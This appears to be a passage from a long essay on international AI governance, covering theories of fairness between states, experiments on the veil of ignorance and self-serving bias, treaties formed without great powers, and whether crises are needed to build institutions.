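The United States knows that it has most of the world's AI compute. Rawls would ask it to disregard this advantage when judging what is fair, because nobody deserves their starting position, but that argument appeals only to those who already want to be just.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier argued that people should accept the limits justice puts on pursuing their own interests only if everyone gains from them. Suppose a leading state would get 40 without an agreement and a weaker state would get 10, while an agreement would raise their total to 80. Gauthier would have each state give up the same proportion of the most it could gain. Here, that means splitting the extra 30 equally, so the leader gets 55 and the weaker state gets 25. A third country that contributed nothing to the gain would get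 none of it.

This satisfies the participation constraint, but the constraint can fail under Gauthier's further condition that no party may count gains it made by worsening another's position. If 20 of the leader's 40 came from exposing the weaker state to danger, the fair starting points would be 20 and 30, and the final shares 35 and 45. The leader would refuse 35, because it could get 40 by carrying on as before. Gauthier replies that bargains based on coercion don't last, since the weaker side has no reason to keep them once the coercion stops. That may be true, but a leader that can resume racing whenever it likes has little to lose if the bargain collapses.

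Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, objected that justice as mutual advantage leaves the weak unprotected when they need protection. A country without chips, money or a large market has nothing to offer the leader, so on Gauthier's view the leader owes it very little. Such agreements are also fragile, because each side will want new terms whenever the balance of power shifts. Barry preferred justice as impartiality, under which rules are fair if nobody could reasonably reject them. He thought people have a motive to follow such rules even when they gain nothing from doing so, because they want to act on terms they can justify to others.

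Many people have that motive, but if a government lacks it, Barry can only call the government unjust and hope that others put pressure on it.

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel doubts that justice requires full equality between states. In a 2005 essay he argued that people owe equality only to those who live with them under common institutions that coerce them and claim to act in their name. In his view, outsiders have weaker claims, such as a claim to relief from extreme poverty. Nagel expects strong global institutions to begin in unjust forms, because powerful states will create only bodies that suit them. Once a body has real power over people, they can demand that it justify itself, as subjects once did with kings. On this view, a US–Chinese agency that ignored everyone else could be the first step towards a fairer one.

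The Security Council is a discouraging example, since its permanent members have kept their privileges through eighty years of demands for fairness. Kings were easier to move because they needed their subjects' taxes. Wiens (2011), in *The Statist Implications of Cosmopolitan Commitments*, draws on a theory that some states develop well because their rulers depend on citizens who can credibly withhold cooperation, and so provide public goods. If the theory also holds between states, a US–Chinese agency would have to listen to countries whose markets or minerals it needed, and could ignore the rest. Wiens also warns that international redistribution can make a ruler less dependent on his citizens' taxes, which is a risk for schemes that would share AI's profits with poor countries' governments.

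### Choosing principles for an AI

Philosophers can only guess what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 2,508 people in Britain. Most of the researchers worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, so a frontier developer paid for some of the best evidence on the subject.

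Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a small bonus. The group's fields ranged from dense to sparse, and an AI assistant would help with the harvest. Participants were told that one player, picked at random, would choose the assistant's principle, either to collect as many trees as possible by helping players with dense fields or to help the most disadvantaged. In fact every participant made this choice, and the other three players were computer programs. Half the participants knew which field they had when they chose, and the rest learned only afterward.

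| Version | Participants | Effect of the veil on the odds of choosing to help the worst-off | Did the veil make people likelier to keep their choice when it would cost them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 239 | 9.3 times higher | Yes |
| Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 times higher | Yes |
| Played live on screen | 891 | 2.2 times higher | Yes |
| Participants knew the others were programs | 253 | 4.5 times higher | No clear difference |
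| Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Odds ratios can make a change look larger than it is in percentages. If 40% of people who knew their field had chosen to help the worst-off, odds 2.6 times as high would mean about 63% behind the veil. Gabriel and McKee (2023) wrote in *How can we build human values into AI?* that the pattern appeared in all five versions, but the paper reports no significant effect when the principles had neutral labels (last row). People behind the veil still mentioned fairness more often in that version, so thinking about fairness may change their choices only when each principle is described in words.

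After the game, the researchers gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In the larger repeat, some people who had gained by helping the worst-off would now lose by it. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. This is the best evidence that the veil might have a lasting effect on someone who turns out to be strong. But the second round was hypothetical, so participants lost no money by keeping the principle, and even in the real round the largest harvesting bonus was £1.50.

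The participants who knew which fields they had resemble today's AI powers more closely than those who didn't. Gabriel and McKee report that these participants tended to choose whichever principle benefited them. Weidinger and colleagues didn't test what happens when one player seems to own the AI, which is how developers see their position. Two of the researchers said in Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023) that such experiments can't replace democratic ways of choosing principles.

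Governments know who is ahead now, but they may be unsure who will be ahead in ten years. This uncertainty constrains them less than a veil of ignorance would. Suppose one rule gives whoever leads in ten years a payoff of 90 and the other side 10, while a more equal rule gives them 70 and 30. A state that cares only about its expected payoff prefers the more equal rule only if it puts its own chance of leading below 50%. A leader that is confident of staying ahead would therefore not support the more equal rule, though the lagging state would.

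### Fairness from where one sits

Knowing their own position also changes what people honestly believe is fair. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment in which people learned that one person had received $25 for seven hours' work and had to say what another deserved for ten. Those who thought they had done the ten hours themselves said $35.24 on average, compared with $30.29 among those who thought someone else had done them.

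Babcock and colleagues studied the same bias in a lawsuit. They assigned 98 business students to be plaintiff or defendant in a $100,000 claim over a motorcycle accident and gave them all the same 27 pages of evidence. Each pair had 30 minutes to settle, and each side paid $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes of negotiation. If they failed to settle, the plaintiff got what a real judge had awarded after reading the file. The results counted towards the students' grades.

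Before bargaining, the students guessed the award and earned a bonus for accuracy, so they had no reason to exaggerate. Plaintiffs still guessed about $22,000 more than defendants on average, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. Among other pairs, who first had to write down the weaknesses of their own case, the gap was under $5,000 and only 4% failed to settle. Telling people about the bias had no effect, because they expected to find it in their opponents and not in themselves.

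The bias seems to arise while people read the evidence. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute it to selective evaluation of information. In a 1995 version of the experiment, 28% of pairs who knew their roles before reading the file failed to settle, compared with 6% of pairs who learned their roles afterwards. Spamann (2024) reports that Hippel and Hoeppner replicated this line of research in 2019.

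Negotiators on AI governance could easily copy both methods. Delegations could list the weaknesses of their own positions before a meeting, and governments could agree on how to interpret a dangerous test result before anyone knows whose model will produce one. Neither method would help if a delegation already understood the other side's case but had instructions to refuse.

Climate negotiations show how parties choose fairness rules that suit their interests. In 2004, Lange, Löschel and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 1,695 people involved in climate policy, and 230 replied. Their paper, *On the Self-serving Use of Equity Principles in International Climate Negotiations*, reports how strongly respondents expected each country or group to support different principles for sharing out emission rights. The table gives the share who expected high or very high support. The G77 is the main coalition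 of developing countries.

| Principle | United States | European Union | G77 and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal emissions per person | 36% | 40% | 60% |
| Equal percentage cuts | 61% | 51% | 29% |
| Costs in proportion to emissions | 41% | 78% | 61% |
| Costs in proportion to national income | 30% | 56% | 66% |
| Exemptions for poor countries | 30% | 53% | 79% |

These perceptions mostly matched the researchers' estimates of what each principle would cost each party. One exception was the EU's perceived support for exempting poor countries, though this would have cost the EU much less than the United States. Asked about motives, 94% of respondents thought material self-interest was important to the American position, and 86% thought so of the G77 and China. Respondents judged their own side more favorably; 75% of those from the G77 and China saw self-interest behind their group's position,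 while 97% of those from the EU saw it there. The published version, Lange, Löschel and colleagues' *On the self-interested use of equity in international climate negotiations* (2010), adds that respondents also credited better motives to regions that backed the principle the respondents themselves preferred.

The survey recorded what insiders believed about other governments, whose motives may have been better than their critics assumed. But governments negotiating over AI could also choose the principle that suits them, and sincerely call it fair. If the world agreed to halve its AI compute from 100 units to 50, equal percentage cuts would leave the United States with 36 units and China with 5, based on Epoch AI's figures for where the chips are. Equal shares per person would leave the United States with about 2 and China with about 9.

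### An offer that the weak can refuse

Fairness has more effect when the weaker side can do something about unfairness. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. In most experiments, proposers offer 40 to 50%, and responders refuse about half of the offers below 20%, although a purely selfish responder would accept any positive offer.

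Offers shrink when the recipient can't refuse them. In this setup, called the dictator game, people give away about 28% on average, according to a 2011 review by Christoph Engel. They give even less when they feel they have earned the money. In a 2002 experiment by Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren, about 95% of dictators gave nothing after earning the money in a test and deciding in complete anonymity. Gaechter and Riedl argue that people treat claims based on history or the status quo as a "moral property right", whatever their legal status. Developers that spent billions of dollars on their models probably feel they have a similar right to them.

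Fair offers in the ultimatum game come partly from a sense of fairness and partly from fear of refusal. That fear depends on the responder's sense of fairness, because only someone who resents a bad offer would give up money to punish it. Poverty can weaken the threat of refusal. In a study published in 2011, economists ran the game in Indian villages for sums worth many months' wages, and responders accepted almost every low offer.

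Unequal outside options also make it harder to agree on what is fair. Suppose two players divide 10, but without a deal the first would get 4 and the second 1. The second player can argue that 5 each is fair. The first can argue that they should split only the gain of 5 from a deal equally, which gives 6.5 and 3.5. In *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining*, Kohnz (2006) writes that there is strong evidence of self-serving judgements in such situations, and examines when they cause bargaining to break down.

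For most countries, AI governance is closer to the dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other has to accept the split. Kenya can refuse to sign an American proposal, but the United States loses little and can keep training models. A Chinese refusal matters more because China has its own frontier developers and rare earths. So the countries with the strongest complaints about fairness are mostly the ones least able to punish unfairness.

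### From individuals to companies and states

None of these experiments involved a company deciding whether to delay a product worth billions of dollars, or a government deciding whether to let in inspectors. Executives also answer to shareholders and diplomats to ministers, so they may feel obliged to be less generous than they would be with their own money. In a 1998 experiment by Bornstein and Yaniv, groups of three deciding jointly in the ultimatum game offered less than individuals did.

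The self-serving bias has more support outside the laboratory than the veil's effect does. Babcock and Loewenstein report a field study of school boards and teachers' unions in Pennsylvania, in which each side listed nearby districts it considered comparable. The districts on the unions' lists paid higher average salaries, and strikes were more common where the two sides' lists differed more. Both sides may have chosen their lists tactically, and the study was not an experiment, but these organisations were bargaining over real money and behaved much as the students had.

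Real lawyers also make predictions that favour their clients. Spamann notes that this could be partly because lawyers choose which side to work for. For the same reason, it is hard to tell why people at frontier developers hold the beliefs they do. An executive who thinks it would be fairest for his company to lead may have formed that view on the job, or taken the job because he already held it.

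States have sometimes accepted large losses for moral reasons. Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807 and then spent sixty years suppressing other countries' slave trades. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain lost nearly 2% of its national income a year and about 5,000 lives to the campaign. Britain was then the world's strongest naval power, and nobody could have forced it to act. Kaufmann and Pape credit religious campaigners who held the balance between the main parties in Parliament. The government acted because enough of the people it depended on at home had accepted the moral argument.

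### Whom fairness does move

A developer depends on its staff in a similar way. In 2018 employees' objections changed Google's conduct for a while. Thousands signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Skilled engineers could easily find other jobs, so they had the kind of credible exit that Wiens describes. Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025.

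Arguments from fairness may also influence governments that belong to neither camp. Many of them want access to AI and resent having rules made without them, so they have reason to prefer a leading state that promises them a voice. Leading states therefore have a reason to talk about fairness whether or not they mean it. China says its new AI organisation will narrow the gap between countries, while Kratsios says that rules based on speculative risks shut poor countries out.

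The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) shows how an appeal to fairness can also serve a state's interests. The conference is a Beijing-based international organisation that grew out of an annual Chinese event, and the report's contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud and Tencent as well as Western academics. The report calls for equality among all countries in developing and using AI, and for a framework centred on the United Nations. It also criticises countries that seek strategic advantage through export controls, though China had announced its own strict export licensing for rare earths a month earlier. Poor countries might well benefit from looser controls on chips, but China would benefit most because it has the developers to use them.

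China's argument that all countries should have an equal part in AI governance isn't wrong just because it serves China's interests, and other governments can use it to make demands of China. Kenya, for example, could ask for the same access to Chinese developers' test results that China's own regulators have. It could also ask Washington for equivalent access to American developers' results, since Kratsios says he doesn't want poor countries shut out. Either government could refuse, but it would then find it harder to win Kenya's support by talking about fairness.

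## What can a body achieve while the most powerful stay out?

If rewards, penalties and arguments all fail to bring the United States and China into a strict AI body, other countries can still found one without them. In September 2026, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the EU moved toward this by issuing a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They want companies to publish safety protocols, backed by mandatory tests and outside review, and governments to report serious incidents to one another, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). They also asked the UN to consider a body that could set standards and check compliance. Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were among the signatories, but the United States and China did not sign.

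Governments have gone ahead with agreements without great powers several times in the past century. The table shows what each agreement needed to take effect and which major powers stayed out.

| Body or treaty | Took effect | What it needed first | Main powers outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations | 1920 | Germany and three of the five main Allied powers | United States |
| Landmine ban | 1999 | Any 40 states | United States, Russia, China, India |
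| International Criminal Court | 2002 | Any 60 states | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Kyoto Protocol | 2005 | 55 states, including industrial countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | United States; China joined but had no target |
| Nuclear test-ban treaty | Not yet | All of 44 named states | United States, Russia, China, India |

### Four that went ahead

The League of Nations could settle disputes between small states. When Greek troops invaded Bulgaria in 1925, the League's council told them to leave, and Greece withdrew and paid compensation. Stronger aggressors ignored it. After Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, most members banned loans to Italy, imports from it and arms sales to it, but they kept selling it oil. The League's experts calculated that an oil embargo would work within about three and a half months if the United States limited its sales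 to their normal level. American companies were selling Italy more oil than usual. The US government had asked them to stop but had no legal power to make them.

American absence was probably not the main reason for the failure. Britain and France still hoped for Italy's support against Germany, and that December their foreign ministers drew up a plan to give Mussolini much of Ethiopia. The United States did cooperate with the League where it risked little. Americans served on its health and drug-control committees, and in 1934 the country joined the International Labour Organization, the League's sister body.

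The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for industrial countries. All 36 countries that remained bound by their targets for 2008 to 2012 met them, nine with the help of purchased credits. But much of the overall fall in their emissions came from the collapse of heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc, before the treaty existed. The economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in 2012 that the treaty itself cut members' domestic emissions by about 7%, but that it didn't reduce the emissions caused by what members consumed, because they imported more goods from countries without targets. Global emissions kept rising. American emissions fell after 2007, mostly because of cheap gas and a recession.

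An AI treaty could fail in the same way if its members restricted training at home but went on buying American and Chinese models.

The landmine ban has the best record of influencing outsiders. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and recorded deaths and injuries fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to under 3,500 in 2013. International trade in the mines almost stopped, although several of the largest producers never joined. In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), Adam Bower argues that the ban and the Criminal Court both influenced states that stayed out. The treaty's own effect is hard to separate from that of the campaign that produced it. The United States stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before the ban, so the campaign may also have led outsiders to show restraint.

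The restraint also depended on most armies being able to do without mines. Russia has laid them widely in Ukraine since 2022, and the United States agreed in 2024 to supply them to Kyiv. In 2025, five members that border Russia decided to leave the treaty. Few governments think they could do without frontier AI, so a ban on one especially repellent use of it would be more likely to influence outsiders than a limit on training.

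The International Criminal Court has some power over citizens of non-member states because it can prosecute crimes committed in a member country, or in one that accepts its jurisdiction, whatever the suspect's nationality. In March 2023 it issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children. He stayed away from a summit that August in South Africa, a member. But Mongolia, also a member, did not arrest him when he visited in 2024. Everyone the court had convicted of war crimes or crimes against humanity by the end of 2025 came from Africa.

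The political scientists Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons found in 2016 that governments tended to kill fewer civilians after joining the International Criminal Court. Rebel groups that wanted international recognition also seemed to respond to its prosecutions. Their analysis controls for many other differences between countries, but governments that join may already have been planning to behave better.

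Powerful outsiders can also attack a body that tries to exercise authority over them. The United States has imposed sanctions on the court's officials. Kahler (2026) writes in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century* that the danger from such governments used to be that they would contribute too little, but now it is that they will dismantle what others have built. An AI body that tried to discipline American developers over the US government's objections should expect similar treatment.

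In all four cases, members changed their own conduct more than they changed anyone else's, and outsiders cooperated mainly when it required little of them. An AI body could therefore still do some useful work without the most powerful developers and states.

### Starting without the leaders

Science is the easiest place to begin, because outsiders can't veto a finding. In 1979, European countries, the United States and Canada signed an air-pollution convention that set up shared monitoring but required no specific cuts. West Germany had opposed strict limits, but began supporting them in 1982 when its own scientists reported dying forests. In 1985, 21 countries agreed to cut sulphur emissions by 30%. Britain refused, but accepted deeper cuts in 1994. By then cheap gas and EU law were also pushing Britain towards cuts, so the science was only part of the reason. The UN's AI panel already plays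 this role. According to The Tribune, it said, without needing an American vote, that the Hugging Face break-in had exposed an "unravelling" of existing safeguards.

A body can also write standards that outsiders find convenient to adopt. Companies often build one product to the strictest rules they face, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for Chatham House, that this effect hasn't yet appeared in AI, and that many governments that might have copied the EU's law have looked elsewhere for a model.

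Some AI rules could still spread to countries outside the body through the companies that follow them. A developer that runs a safety test to sell in Europe already has the result when it sells elsewhere, so it has no reason to pay for a less informative test at home. But if Europe required a three-month wait before release, the developer would wait only there, because delaying worldwide would cost more. A body without the leading states should therefore expect its testing methods to spread further than its limits on release.

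Members can make it easy for a leading state to join later. When Trump pulled the United States out of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, in 2017, the other eleven countries went ahead with it. They suspended 22 provisions, most of which the United States had wanted, and could restore them if it returned. It hasn't, but Britain has joined, and Kahler notes that China is among seven applicants. A trade agreement can attract members by reserving its benefits for them. An AI body would need something similar to offer, such as shared test results or early warning of attacks.

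Kahler also suggests that some global negotiations may go better without the United States, given its recent conduct in them. The remaining participants can agree on stricter terms. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, likewise prefer many overlapping groups to one central body, with each coalition growing from a core. But they accept that the core must include the right countries. For military AI, they think wider consensus is impossible until the United States and China agree.

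### When a clause hands out vetoes

A minimum participation clause protects the first states to sign from being bound alone, but it can also let a single state block the whole treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, can take effect only once ratified by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors at the time. India objected to being on the list and never signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, China has waited for the United States to ratify, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Nine of the 44 required ratifications are now missing, so the treaty has no legal force, even though about 180 states have ratified it at some point.

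The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has achieved something even though holdouts have kept it from taking effect. Its organisation runs some 300 monitoring facilities, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. No other country openly tested a bomb between 1999 and 2025. The treaty may have had little to do with that, since the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had all stopped testing by 1992. China, however, stopped only weeks before it signed. The organisation still cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect, so the holdouts have blocked the part that would intrude on them most.

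Kyoto's clause required ratification by countries producing 55% of the relevant emissions, rather than by a list of named countries. The United States produced 36%, so the treaty could reach the threshold without it, but only if Russia, with 17%, took part. Russia ratified in November 2004, six months after the EU agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. The clause prevented the United States from blocking the treaty alone, but it gave Russia bargaining power when the United States stayed out.

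The choice of percentage matters even more for AI because compute is so concentrated. About 72% of it is in the United States and 10% in China, so a treaty that takes effect only once its members host more than 28% could not start without the United States. A threshold above 90% would give China a veto as well. A threshold of 15% would let other countries start alone, but the clause would then give them almost no protection against being undercut.

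Drafters could avoid this choice by setting different conditions for different duties to take effect. A duty to report serious incidents might begin once any 20 members had joined, since they would benefit from warning one another whoever else joined. Limits on training might wait until both leading states had ratified. The original Trans-Pacific Partnership shows the danger of setting one condition for a whole agreement. It could take effect only if countries with 85% of the group's combined output ratified it, which gave the United States a veto. The eleven countries that carried on without the United States had to write a new agreement, which needed only six ratifications.

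Some goals can't be achieved without the leading states. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research while leaving today's safe applications available. They build it around a coalition led by the United States and China. If neither country joined, the treaty would halt very little of the training and research it is meant to restrict.

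### Do major institutions need a crisis?

Chesterman thinks leading states will build serious institutions only after a catastrophe. He writes that there would have been no League of Nations without the First World War, and that the taboo against chemical weapons stems in large part from that war's trench warfare. He treats climate change as a warning, because governments still struggle to act on it even though scientists broadly agree about the problem. AI is moving faster, and there is less agreement about it.

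The Montreal Protocol, the exception he allows, is the obvious test. Scientists first warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. In March 1985, governments signed a framework convention without binding cuts, and two months later British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed on limits in September 1987, although there had been no war, nobody could identify a victim, and scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole.

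The crisis thesis predicts very little if any alarming discovery, such as the ozone hole, counts as a crisis, since climate scientists have made plenty of them. The interests of the industrial powers explain Montreal better. The hole made these states hurry towards limits that already suited them. On this view, a catastrophe is one way to change what leading states want, and they don't need one if they already want the agreement. The World Trade Organization began in 1995 after nearly eight years of negotiation, with no disaster to force it, although it grew out of a 1947 trade pact.

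Crises also often fail to produce institutions. Wilkinson and colleagues compared three crises. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to a new Financial Stability Board and stricter rules for banks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 locked computers in British hospitals and elsewhere. It led Britain to centralise its response to cyberattacks, but produced little international governance because no institution had the authority or the plans. COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts and led to a pandemic agreement whose key provisions are weak or non-binding.

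They conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if it harms all the major powers alike, its cause is clear, experts in the field have authority, and institutions able to respond already exist. Three cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, and the researchers drew the conditions from the same cases they use to illustrate them. Still, the conditions help explain what happened in 2026. Everyone knew whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the harm was small and fell on a few organisations, and no international body had a procedure for handling such an incident.

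### What should be ready

The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 shows how much preparation can matter. Soviet officials told other countries nothing until Swedish instruments picked up the radiation two days later. By 26 September, governments had agreed on a convention requiring members to report such accidents promptly, and it took effect a month later. They could move so fast because the negotiators already had guidelines on the same subject to turn into a treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published them in 1985, when few governments cared about them.

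By mid-November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face break-in, the US–Chinese incident channel still wasn't working. The comparison with Chernobyl is a little unfair, because that accident had frightened a whole continent, but officials could have prepared the missing pieces in advance. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents to it. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

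Wilkinson and colleagues want treaty texts drafted in advance, with the main duties fixed and the rest in separate parts, so that governments can choose the parts that suit the emergency. They point to the 2016 amendment that extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants. A full draft had existed for years before governments were willing to adopt it. They also recommend giving national AI testing institutes formal crisis powers that take effect under conditions set in advance, and preparing technical means to shut down a dangerous model. Those technical means would help even if no treaty followed.

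### Leicht's case for preparing to react

The policy researcher Anton Leicht goes further, arguing in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that governments will almost certainly not agree on meaningful rules before advanced AI arrives, so people working on international governance should mostly prepare for what comes after. He wrote the essay early in Trump's second term, but his argument doesn't depend only on who is president.

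Leicht concludes that no large AI power has a real incentive to promote terms that the others could accept. The United States wants little from other countries on AI. It could restrain its developers with its own laws, and what it wants from allies is mostly military or commercial. China would struggle to lead because countries that depend on American chips and models would fear joining a Chinese project. Both countries would have to reveal closely guarded secrets to make an agreement verifiable. Middle powers know less about AI than the states they want to restrain and have little leverage over them, and their proposals can look like attempts to catch up.

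He adds that timing is a problem, because governments disagree about how important AI is and each will change its mind, perhaps several times, during treaty negotiations. His example is the EU's AI Act, which began as technical market regulation, then nearly failed when AI became politically important and ministers reopened what their officials had settled.

Leicht therefore expects heads of government to make narrow deals in a hurry. His models are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, signed once Britain could no longer afford a naval race and the United States had little need for more ships, and the 2015 agreement to limit Iran's nuclear programme. China and Russia backed the Iran deal because it dealt with one danger from one country. He admits the deal didn't last. He also warns that leaders in a crisis can make terrible decisions, as he thinks they did at Versailles in 1919 when they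 sidelined their experts. He proposes getting more governments to understand AI before a crisis and keeping short, practical proposals ready for officials to use at short notice.

### The reply, and what 2026 adds

The most serious objection to waiting for a catastrophe to create political will is that the catastrophe might leave nobody alive to react. Scher and colleagues fear that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Leicht could answer that a good reason to want a treaty doesn't give Washington or Beijing a reason to sign one. He would also expect smaller shocks to come first, and the 2026 break-ins were shocks of that kind. Nobody knows whether a larger warning will come in time.

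Supporters of early institutions can also use the evidence on crises against him. Wilkinson and colleagues share his view that the leading states are deadlocked, but they find that governments respond best when they can use existing bodies, experts and monitoring systems. The nuclear agency had been running for almost thirty years before Chernobyl. Proposals written in advance would have been a poor substitute for its staff, and somebody has to keep such proposals up to date.

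Leicht predicted the form of the year's agreements rather well. After a scare, the presidents dealt with AI alongside trade at summits and produced a narrow channel for incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classifies the results as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, and notes that the agreements include no verification. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks these measures may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

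But Leicht's claim about incentives is too sweeping. The two governments did find terms that both could accept that year, because neither wants to mistake a runaway program for an attack. Kahler expects this pattern, since rivals who want to avoid the same outcome can cooperate with little formal organization, as nuclear powers do when they agree on rules for handling a crisis. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), from a security policy centre in Geneva, argues that the major powers are starting to agree about catastrophic risks in general. That reading is more hopeful than the texts support, because governments can agree that a risk exists without committing to reduce it.

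Middle powers have also started paying attention sooner than Leicht expected, as September's call for control shows. But they haven't gained much leverage, and neither the call nor the UN panel's verdict on the break-in has visibly changed American policy.

Both sides want preparation, but they disagree about whether standing bodies are worth the diplomatic effort. Leicht's own point about timing supports having a small one. If governments' concerns keep shifting and the technology changes every few months, a draft treaty written in 2026 may be useless by 2028 unless someone revises it. A few dozen countries could pay for a small staff to keep a draft incident-reporting treaty up to date, rehearse its use and maintain a list of contacts. They wouldn't need permission from the United States or China, and either country could sign the current version whenever it wanted to.
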